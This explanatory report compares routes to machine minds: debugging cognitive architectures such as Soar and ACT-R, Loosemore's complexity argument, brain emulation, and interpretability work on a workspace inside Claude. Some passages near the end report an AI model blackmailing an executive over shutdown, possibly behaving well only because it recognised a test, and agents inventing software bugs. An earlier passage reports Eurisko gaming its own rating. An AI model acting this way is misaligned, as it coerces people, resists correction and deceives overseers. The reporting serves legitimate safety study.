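Checking whether each part does its job works only if the list of jobs is complete. The arithmetic team's calculator dropped the ninth digit even though every line of its program did what the author intended. Psychologists know far less about minds than engineers know about calculators, so a list of the mind's jobs is more likely to be incomplete.

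### How would each kind of failure show?

Suppose a team builds a robot with the design of a human mind and asks it to make tea, a task Sloman wanted his robot to do, but the robot fails.

The team may have left out a mechanism, such as a way of remembering to do something later. The robot puts the kettle on, goes to look for cups and never comes back. Every module passes its tests, because none was designed to remind the robot about the kettle. The only clue is that the robot fails similarly at other tasks, leaving taps running and forgetting to pass on messages. Somebody has to notice what these failures have in common and realise that the design lacks a mechanism for it.

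A correct mechanism with the wrong setting is easier to recognise. In ACT-R's memory equation, the contribution of each encounter fades as t^−0.5, where t is the time in seconds since the encounter. If the team typed −0.8 instead, the robot would take t^0.3 times as long as it should to retrieve something it had met once. That is twice as long after 10 seconds and about 30 times as long after a day. The error grows smoothly with the delay and shrinks smoothly as the team corrects the setting. Psychologists have measured human forgetting in detail, so the team would know what to aim for. If several settings are wrong, though, one error can hide another, as in a neural-level copy.

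Parts may also work alone but not together. The robot might recognise cups in every vision test and walk steadily in every walking test, but drop the tray when it has to do both, because each module overwrites the other's data in a shared workspace. Such a fault may depend on timing and so appear only some of the time. Tests of single modules won't reveal it, and there are many combinations to test, since ten modules can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

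Finally, the design may be sound but lack years of learning. The robot would then be clumsy at almost everything unfamiliar and would gradually improve, and the team would have to decide how long to wait. Rosenbloom (2025), in *In Search of Insight*, a memoir of his work on Soar and other architectures, recalls how he and Allen Newell looked for a single formula behind the way people speed up with practice. They settled on a power law:

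T = A + B(N + E)^−α

T is the time a task takes and N is the number of attempts so far. E counts any earlier practice, A is the fastest time the person can reach, and B and α are constants. Other psychologists have disputed the exact formula, but it illustrates the team's difficulty. If A and E are zero and α is 0.3, ten times as much practice halves the time. Between the 10,000th attempt and the 11,000th, the time falls by less than 3%. A robot that is still learning at that rate looks almost the same as one that has reached A, the limit of its design, so the team could easily abandon a good design or spend years training a bad one.

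### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore's objection concerns missing mechanisms and parts that don't work together, and it implies that builders might never identify either. Loosemore published it in 2007 as *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*. The argument has five steps:

1. Some systems made of many interacting parts behave in regular ways that nobody can derive from the rules of the parts.
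2. Systems tend to be like this when their parts adapt and depend on one another in tangled ways.
3. Any mind that learns about the world for itself probably contains such parts.
4. Its intelligence may therefore depend on interactions that nobody can derive from the parts.
5. So a design in which every part looks right may not work, and inspecting the parts may not show why.

For the first step, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006) uses Conway's Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. None of these rules involves movement, yet one pattern of five live cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. Loosemore says nobody will ever find equations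 that turn the rules into a complete list of such patterns. People find the patterns by running the game or by searching with a computer.

He says most systems of many adapting parts become chaotic when switched on, and others lock into one state. Only a few produce the interesting kind of order. An AGI system with sensible rules for handling knowledge and some well-organised facts may run quite well until it "gradually seizes up". He compares this to covering a gently curved surface with a flat pattern of tiles. The first tiles fit, and the mismatch appears only as the area grows. He concludes that nobody can know whether a design works until a complete version has grown up in a real environment.

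In a later explanation, Loosemore suggested that a working mind may need a few mechanisms that make no sense at the level of thoughts. For example, each concept might carry a number that represents nothing in particular but stops any one concept from dominating the others. Nobody could have deduced that the number was necessary, and a designer who wanted a tidy system would leave it out. The system would then fail, and its builders would try to fix the parts they understood.

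Loosemore's claim is weaker than that of Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is impossible, as they argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. He thinks people can build it, but not by deriving the parts from the behaviour they want. He sees strong signs that every AGI design must be complex in his sense, but says he isn't certain.

Programmers can reply that people write useful programs every day, even though no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. Hobbyists have even built working computers inside Conway's Game of Life out of gliders and other patterns. They didn't need to derive the glider from the rules, because once somebody had found it by experiment, they could use it as a component.

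Loosemore replies that he is generalising from systems people have studied, not relying on a mathematical limit. He says nearly every proposal for AGI contains the kind of tangled mechanisms that make such systems unpredictable, especially once it includes an account of how the mind develops. ACT-R avoids some of this tangle because its modules share only what fits in their buffers and only one rule acts at a time. Its builders can often work out by hand what a small model will do. But after long practice, a model runs partly on rules it has generated, and no one has checked how those rules interact over years of learning.

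The argument is also hard to test. Loosemore predicted that researchers who ignored it would keep starting new approaches, making progress on separate abilities and failing to join them together. He thought AI had been doing this for fifty years, but the field could have the same history if the problem were simply difficult. He admitted that these researchers would never find clear evidence that he was right, because they could always conclude that the problem needed more work. His argument is a reasonable warning about what researchers can miss by inspection, but it doesn't establish that a carefully built cognitive-level copy would fail.

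### Comparing a hundred designs a week

Loosemore's remedy was to start close to the human mind and find out by experiment which mechanisms make it work. He wanted software that would let someone who wasn't an expert programmer build 100 different cognitive systems. The researcher would give them all the same experiences, examine what happened inside them and compare their behaviour side by side. This would take a week, and the researcher would try another 100 the week after.

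Michael Wilson objected on the SL4 list in October 2005 that designs invented that fast would have to be either very simple or very similar. If software expanded simple descriptions into full systems, the search would skip most of the possibilities. If the designs differed only slightly, the search would move too slowly through an enormous space. The search might work if intelligence divided neatly into modules, somebody had already built them all, and only the connections between them were left to find, but then the hard work would be building the modules.

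The practical reason to stay close to the human design is that experiments on people can rule out most of the alternative designs. Suppose a mind has ten mechanisms, such as one for forgetting and one for choosing between rules, and psychologists have proposed five forms of each. There are then 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible designs, and testing them at 100 a week would take nearly 1,900 years. If experiments narrow each mechanism to two forms, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, designs remain, and testing them would take about ten weeks.

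The ten-week estimate is optimistic. For each mechanism, one of the two candidates must be right. If psychologists have a 90% chance of including the right form in each pair, and their errors are independent, all ten pairs will include it only 35% of the time. There must also be no eleventh mechanism. If there is one, all 1,024 designs may fail, and the failures won't reveal what is missing. The estimate also leaves out numerical settings. If each design has just two uncertain settings with ten possible values each, the search takes nearly 20 years.

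| What the team assumes | Designs to test | Time at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Five forms of each mechanism | 9,765,625 | Nearly 1,900 years |
| Two forms of each mechanism | 1,024 | About ten weeks |
| Two forms of each, and two settings with ten values each | 102,400 | Nearly 20 years |
| Five forms of each, but the team can judge every mechanism separately | 50 | Half a week |

The last row shows why Loosemore's argument matters so much here. If the team can tell that one mechanism is right while the other nine are still wrong, it needs only 50 tests. The search becomes huge when the team can't see a mechanism's value until the others are right too. Real minds may well fall between these extremes, so that a partly correct design would partly work.

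The rate of 100 a week also assumes that the team can recognise a good design with a short test. If each system needed a year of experience first, the team would have to keep 5,200 systems running at once to finish 100 a week. As Wilson pointed out, somebody would still have to write the 20 candidate mechanisms and make them fit together in every combination. AI systems can now write variants of a program much faster than people could in 2005, but that doesn't make it quicker to test whether an inexperienced mind will become intelligent.

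Loosemore later proposed model generators in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, which would remove the need to write the designs one by one. But designs in the same family would tend to be similar, as Wilson had expected, so the approach depends on choosing the right families.

Wilson also objected on safety grounds to Loosemore's plan to give small systems different motives, let them interact in virtual worlds and watch for signs of breakdown. He conceded that the idea did not seem unreasonable, but called it "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic". He saw dangers and difficulties both in doing the experiments and in generalising from their results, and thought that trying to find a safe set of motives by trial and error would probably get everyone killed.

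### The precedent of Eurisko

Wilson also denied that the method was new. Loosemore had challenged him to name one case where someone systematically varied the mechanisms of a complete AGI, and Wilson named Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat began in the 1970s to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb). Lenat tried hundreds of handwritten heuristics and many changes to the program's structure, and Eurisko also modified itself. Wilson thought researchers usually end up working this way when a system performs worse than they hoped.

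Rosenbloom spent his first year as a graduate student on the project that became Eurisko, and remembers little progress. Lenat later said that nothing good came out of it for the first five years. Eurisko then designed fleets that won a national space-battle game tournament in 1981 and 1982. The game gave Lenat a clear score for each design, but nobody has such a score for general intelligence.

Lenat also described a bug in which one of Eurisko's new heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible rating, though nobody could see what it was doing so well. His team watched it closely and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. The team could find the fault because the heuristics were readable, but they also had to watch this one run.

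Eurisko is stronger evidence against Loosemore's timetable than against his method. In his 2007 paper, he claimed that the few earlier attempts at something similar produced impressive results quickly, but Eurisko took years. Loosemore wanted to compare many complete systems that resembled the human mind, whereas Lenat kept revising one program and wasn't trying to copy the mind. Eurisko therefore doesn't show what Loosemore's comparison would find.

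### What was wrong with Soar's memory for facts?

The history of Soar shows how builders repaired a real architecture. By the mid-1980s Soar had one kind of long-term memory, which held rules, and one way to learn, called chunking. When Soar's rules didn't determine what to do next, it reached an impasse and worked out an answer. Chunking then turned that work into a new rule, so next time Soar could respond at once.

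Chunking was good for learning skills but awkward for learning facts. Suppose somebody tells Soar that *inu* means "dog". Chunking builds a rule whose conditions include whatever Soar used to reach its answer. Here that includes the word "dog", so the rule would supply "dog" only if "dog" was already present. In 1987 Rosenbloom, John Laird and Newell published a workaround they called data chunking. Soar assembled the answer from pieces already in its memory and used the word it had been given only to guide the assembly, which kept that word out of the new rule's conditions.

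Rosenbloom was pleased that data chunking required no new mechanism. It let Soar learn and recall facts, but Soar had to interrupt its other activities to do so, when it needed to carry on with them at the same time. Laird eventually gave Soar separate memories for facts, with their own ways of learning, and these essentially replaced data chunking. They were part of the version he described in a 2012 book, 25 years after the data-chunking paper.

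The memory would have passed a test of whether it could store a fact. The problem was how storing a fact affected the rest of the system, so this was a failure of parts that work alone but not together. It also came from a design principle rather than a faulty module. Soar's developers had wanted at most one module for each major capability, partly for elegance. Rosenbloom recalls that by the late 1990s he could find no way to make further progress on Soar while keeping it simple, and he left architecture research for about a decade. Laird dropped the restriction and continued working on Soar.

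The amnesic patient H.M. had given psychologists evidence for separate memory systems before work on Soar began, and ACT-R's design includes the separation. So Loosemore's advice to stay close to the human mind would have helped in this case. But nobody had to compare thousands of designs to repair Soar.

Other faults in the same line of work were also hard to trace to one part. Before Soar, Rosenbloom developed XAPS, in which rules also passed around "activation", numbers a little like the activity of neurons. He found that unrestricted activation sometimes produced impressive behaviour but usually led to an uncontrollable mess. It also caused trouble for chunking, because the architecture based decisions on activation levels that its rules couldn't access, so learned rules could hardly take them into account. The third version of XAPS had no activation.

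Chunking was easy to build in isolation, but Rosenbloom struggled to make it create the right rules at the right moments and use them automatically in any kind of task. He made essentially no progress for at least a year. The solution was to let impasses trigger the learning, since an impasse occurs exactly where the system lacks knowledge.

Rosenbloom later tried for years, without success, to add chunking to Sigma, his newer architecture. He had invented the mechanism with Newell, knew what it was supposed to do, and could read and change any line of Sigma. His failure suggests that a clear description of a part is not enough to make it work with the rest of a mind. He had much more success with reinforcement learning and memory for past events, which he built from mechanisms Sigma already had.

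### Is it easier to debug, or only easier to describe?

ACT-R is a better argument for the cognitive-level route. Pavlik and Anderson could find and fix its mistake about spaced practice because the memory equation served one narrow purpose and gave numerical predictions that experiments could check. A team that had copied neurons without understanding them might have noticed the same error but not known which of billions of synapses to adjust.

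The advantage shrinks when one mechanism supports many abilities. Rosenbloom values designs in which a few general mechanisms combine to produce a wide range of abilities, and Soar used chunking for several kinds of learning and for storing plans. Such a design is easy to describe, but a failure in planning might come from chunking, from the rules it learned earlier or from Soar's search, and a repair to chunking could damage everything else that depends on it. Separate modules make it easier to find a fault in one ability, but they also add connections that can fail.

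Builders may also disagree about whether they have found a fault in the theory. According to Rosenbloom, architectures such as Soar and ACT-R usually have no complete specification apart from the program itself, only informal descriptions in papers and even less formal ideas in their developers' heads. The program mixes the theory with code that is there only to make it run, so when a model fails, its builders can change that code and leave the theory alone. Loosemore accused AI researchers of something similar, comparing them to the astronomers who kept adding circles to an Earth-centred model of the planets, which improved the fit but left the basic design wrong.

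When a known part has the wrong setting or gives the wrong output, a cognitive-level copy is probably easier to debug than a brain copied without understanding how it works. That covers many everyday faults. If a mechanism is missing or the parts are combined badly, the builders mainly have a clearer description of a system that doesn't work. They can still make a change in an afternoon and try again, which a team with a faulty brain scan often can't, but they have to think of the right change first.

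Researchers also need to know whether a change made the copy better overall. They have held workshops and written papers on how to evaluate cognitive architectures rigorously, but Rosenbloom says none has truly succeeded. A team could repair its robot's memory for kettles, find that the robot has become slightly worse at conversation, and have no agreed way to decide whether to keep the repair.

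## Does artificial general intelligence need either copy, and which would come first?

Engineers may not need to copy the brain. Tim Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, points out that they rarely build machines by copying animals in detail. Birds showed that flight was possible, but the inventors of aircraft didn't scan a bird, and a helicopter is not much like one. Engineers didn't design water filters by scanning kidneys either. Tyler expects other kinds of machine intelligence to arrive well before anyone can emulate a brain. He thinks few people will still want an emulation by then, just as few now want aeroplanes with flapping wings.

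The comparison between birds and aircraft shows that different mechanisms can perform the same function, as Marr argued using the example of a cash register. It is a weaker guide to how AGI will be built. An aircraft only has to carry a load through the air, so its designers could leave out a bird's other abilities, such as landing on a twig or feeding itself. An AGI has to match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, so its designers can leave out much less. Aircraft designers could also measure a wing's lift before flying with it, but there is no equally good measure of general intelligence.

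Tyler also rejects the comparison between a brain emulation and the software that lets a new computer run an old machine's programs. Such software is worth writing only because it is simpler than the programs it runs. He thinks the reverse is true of the brain, because its large-scale structure mostly organises itself out of small parts and experience. Most of the complexity is therefore in the parts, which an emulator has to model, and in the environment. A scan of an adult would capture the results of that experience, but the parts would be just as complicated.

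Tyler's economic argument has held up better. The organisations best placed to pay for machine intelligence, such as search companies and hedge funds, want something huge with superhuman abilities, while a scanned brain is a human-sized controller that still needs a body. Nobody would buy a half-finished emulation either. Tyler accepts that a copied adult wouldn't need schooling, but says a program can learn quickly from material on the internet, which is roughly how developers train large language models.

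### What did trained models take from the brain?

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* traces the artificial neuron to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as logic devices that are either on or off. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, which gave each connection a weight and learned by adjusting the weights when its predictions were wrong. The perceptron drew partly on the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that the brain strengthens the pathways it uses. Fukushima later took his idea for image recognition from the visual cortex.

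Little else in modern networks comes from the brain. They learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and did not come directly from neuroscience. Matching the complexity of a single real neuron takes between five and eight layers of artificial ones. The historian Matthew Cobb calls the original McCulloch and Pitts scheme "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. Developers of language models didn't copy the wiring from a connectome or build in ACT-R's modules.

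These models can still do a great deal. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) links to a robotics test in which the company's language model Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on tasks that people had completed less than a year earlier. Another Claude model, Opus 4.5, can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down any steps. Researchers who looked inside it found 21, then 42, then 49. The robotics result comes from a company testing its own product, and speed on a fixed set of tasks does not show that a model can do every intellectual task.

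Brain researchers and AI developers disagree about how far this can go. Cobb told Quanta Magazine that such systems "do not understand anything", and that even a maggot knows things about the world in a way no computer does. Srikanth Ramaswamy, a neuroscientist at Newcastle University, said they had no way to reason like a human brain and that adding biological detail would help. In preliminary work, his team found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. The arithmetic inside Opus 4.5 is strong evidence that language models can reason to some extent, though it doesn't show that they reason as people do.

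The most confident case on the other side is about computing power. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) reprints a passage by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow more than ten-billion-fold during the 2020s. The older trend in computer chips, at its best, gave a 10- to 30-fold increase per decade. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know how much computing power AGI needs, but he argues that growth this large will probably take developers past that amount. This assumes that some amount of computing power is enough when combined with the methods companies are likely to find along the way, which nobody has shown.

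### A workspace that nobody designed

Trained models might still come to resemble the brain without anyone copying it. One possible resemblance is a global workspace, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. He pictured the mind as many specialist processors that work in parallel, mostly without communicating. A little information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it and people can talk about it and reason with it. ACT-R's buffers do a similar job, so a team copying the mind's design would build something like this workspace on purpose.

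Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace in Claude. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. After the last layer, a fixed table turns the list into a score for every token that could come next.

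The researchers wanted to find patterns in the middle layers that dispose the model to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the list of numbers at that layer for the token in position t, and h_final(t′) is the list at the last layer for the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a tiny change in h(t) would alter h_final(t′). The researchers averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts. They can then multiply the model's current numbers by J and apply the fixed table to get a ranked list of words.

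The average distinguishes patterns that make a word more likely across many contexts from those that do so in only one. Suppose one pattern raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every prompt, while another raises it by 20 in a single prompt and does nothing in the other 999. The averages are 2 and 0.02, so only the first counts as a "spider" pattern. The researchers call their method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J. They use "J-space" to mean the set of states that can be made by combining a small number of these patterns.

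Researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although the word is in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swapping the pattern produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

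A workspace should also serve many purposes at once. The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a broader set of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 worked, rising to 101 when the edit was twice as strong. Number swaps failed most often, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them in a form the lens can't read.

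The J-space patterns make up 6% to 7% of the variation in the model's representation of a typical concept. Swapping that small part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped the rest, even after they scaled both changes to the same size. This is the best evidence that the J-space has a special role and isn't just a convenient place to read information that the model uses everywhere.

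Routine work seems to bypass the J-space. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there while the model was processing a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position across a wide band of layers, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. It did better at mathematics when it could write out the steps.

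In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the result a landmark. They helped develop the theory that a network of neurons forms the brain's workspace, so they are experts with a stake in the answer. They also list several differences, which the table combines with those that Gurnee and colleagues and Anthropic describe.

| Feature | Human workspace, according to the theory | Claude |
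|---|---|---|
| How information spreads | Signals loop back through the same circuits | Signals pass once through successive layers |
| Physical basis | Special neurons with long connections | Patterns across ordinary units |
| Capacity | Usually three or four items | About 25 word patterns, perhaps six distinct ideas |
| Contents | Words, images, sounds and planned movements | Almost entirely words |
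| Access to earlier contents | Fades within seconds | The model can look up earlier parts of the text |

In the theory, information also enters the workspace suddenly, with one interpretation winning. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model mixtures of two country names. In the early layers, the model's state varied in proportion to the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, its state stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of limited capacity but doubt that the limits match those of people.

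Some of the findings may depend on the method. The lens detects words, so any workspace it found would be made of words, and it misses any concept that takes more than one token to name. The researchers also don't know what determines which information enters the J-space, and they didn't show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialists. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, though the company says that Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example.

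Nobody programmed the workspace, and it existed before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text was apparently enough to produce it. It is less clear whether this counts as "unaided", because people wrote most of the text, and models that learn to predict human reasoning may pick up some of its organisation. Alternatively, the researchers suggest that any network that has to use one intermediate result for many purposes may develop a common format for it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look for a workspace in a network that had learned multi-step tasks without any human writing.

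Either way, developers got the workspace, an important part of the mind's design, without copying it. But Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude has no body and no enduring memory of past episodes, whereas cognitive architectures such as Soar include a memory for events. Getting the workspace without copying it weakens the case that engineers must copy the whole design, but they may still find it useful to copy missing parts.

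### Would a partial copy come before a working emulation?

Efforts to build a whole brain emulation may produce brain-like AI first. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon says emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience to interpret the images. Progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI. She thinks neuroscience is the likeliest bottleneck and that more funding could ease it, but the resulting discoveries would also help the designers of brain-like AI.

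Eth explains why neuromorphic AGI, which follows the brain only loosely, might come before brain emulation. An emulator must reproduce the brain in detail, including its roughly 200 less common signalling chemicals and whatever computation happens inside single cells. A neuromorphic designer can fill any gaps with algorithms that do the same job differently. Eth doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without nanoscale probes, which are sensors that could record inside living tissue. A neuromorphic designer could probably manage without them.

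Later critics of emulation on online forums have taken the argument further. They say an emulation needs accurate models of many kinds of cell, synapse and slow chemical change, and researchers will master the easy ones years before the hard ones. Researchers may therefore know enough to copy how people learn before they know enough to copy a person. A secretive project that tried to avoid such knowledge would still have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, and anyone could use a scanner good enough for a whole brain to scan a piece of cortex.

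The logic is sound, because a project that can stop early will usually finish before one that has to complete everything. But it depends on the untested assumption that a partial copy would be useful enough to justify stopping. The copy would have to work without the missing parts and be better than what AI companies already have. The fly models reproduce feeding signals and a few reflexes, which are of little use to someone building a general reasoner.

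Investors are willing to fund brain-inspired AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build such models to reduce the power that AI consumes. The company says that a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain. The investment shows that someone would quickly pay for a useful discovery about the brain, but it doesn't show that anyone has made one.

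Eth would speed up development of the probes rather than avoid emulation research, because emulation needs them most. The probes would also help neuromorphic AGI catch up with ordinary AI. He thinks it would be worse for neuromorphic AGI to arrive before ordinary AGI, but he expects that gap to be wider than the one between emulation and neuromorphic AGI. Suppose the probes help each group gain five years on the one ahead of it. If emulation would otherwise arrive three years after neuromorphic AGI, it now arrives before it. If neuromorphic AGI would otherwise arrive fifteen years after ordinary AGI, it still arrives later. The argument depends on the sizes of the two gaps, which nobody knows.

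Koene, who founded the emulation charity Carboncopies, recommends continuing emulation research for a different reason, as a hedge in case AI progress slows before reaching AGI. Aschenbrenner expected progress to slow sharply in the early 2030s, once companies were spending between $100 billion and $1 trillion on a single computer cluster and could hardly spend more. If they hadn't reached AGI by then, Koene argues, they would need new ideas, which might well have to come from the brain. He prefers emulation research to neuroscience in general because it would show how the brain's different algorithms work together, and because a model of one particular piece of tissue would let researchers follow a single thought from beginning to end.

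This is a good reason to study brain circuits, but it partly confirms the fears of Salamon and Eth. If the main benefit is new algorithms for AI companies, the hedge leads to brain-inspired AI, possibly decades before anyone has a working emulation.

Salamon also mentions the opposite order, in which a partly controlled AGI helps people make emulations, which then help build a more advanced AGI. Trained models have come so far without brain data that this order now looks more plausible than an emulation arriving first. Emulation would then come too late for anyone hoping to use it as the first safe step.

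### Which route would be safest?

The order matters because one route may be safer than the other. Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity, since they would start with human values. Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about recognising dangerous people. He also thinks a faulty emulation would be easier to stop, because billions of people have human-level intelligence and none has taken over the world.

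Eth describes safety as a J-shaped curve, which is a sketch not based on measurements. An AI designed from scratch has no human values, but its design may be clean enough for people to add some. A neuromorphic AGI also lacks compassion, and its messier design makes human values harder to add. A full emulation is the messiest but has human values from the start, so Eth ranks it safest and the neuromorphic design least safe.

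According to Eth, Nick Bostrom agrees about the middle of the curve but seems to prefer designing AI from scratch to emulation. Bostrom reasons that emulations would eventually face a second dangerous transition, when somebody built a more powerful AI, so it might be better to go through only that one. Eth replies that emulated researchers would handle the second transition better than biological ones because they could think faster.

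Salamon gives the example of the United States, which was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building an atomic bomb. If a country had the same lead in emulation and could run its emulated researchers 1,000 times faster than people, the researchers would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety. But this assumes a great surplus of computing power. At the Fudan simulation's 1/120 of natural speed, the researchers would have about 12 days.

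Human motives are not always reassuring either. Tyler notes that people get angry easily and that an emulation might have a psychotic breakdown. An emulated person might also refuse the work its owners planned for it. Eth expects the public to choose fairly ethical donors at first, but concedes that a competitive market would later select emulations for profit. Salamon warns that owners could save a copy at its most productive moment and restart it whenever its feelings changed.

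The claim about human motives also applies only to a nearly exact copy. Builders who can't measure part of the brain may train an artificial substitute for it until the whole system performs well. Testing whether the system does useful work is much easier than testing whether it cares about anyone, so training would tend to restore its abilities before its motives. Such a system might pass for human in a short conversation and then become less human as its artificial parts learned. A brain-inspired design could leave out human motives from the beginning. Byrnes, for one, thinks an AGI could work without people's social instincts.

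Eth, like Hanson, expects a copied brain to work despite small copying mistakes. But mistakes that leave its reasoning intact could still change its character. Some people with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes score normally on intelligence tests but behave recklessly or show little concern for others.

Trained models have changed the comparison since Eth wrote in 2017. He asked how anyone could explicitly specify a value such as fairness to a machine designed from scratch. Language models learn from text how people use the word, but that doesn't ensure they will act fairly. Anthropic describes a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and never did. The lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns like these, the model sometimes did threaten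 blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

People can use the lens to look for such problems and perhaps correct them. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. They warn that a thoroughly practised bad habit might bypass the J-space, as fluent Spanish does. The builders of a blind brain copy would have no similar tool until someone worked out which patterns of activity to read.

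Nobody has yet built an emulation or a brain-inspired AGI to compare with these models. The most important premise for emulation is that errors would damage a copy's abilities at least as soon as its motives, so a dangerous copy would also be incompetent. Researchers could first test this on a mouse emulation by gradually adding errors and seeing whether it stopped caring for its pups before it lost the ability to learn a maze.
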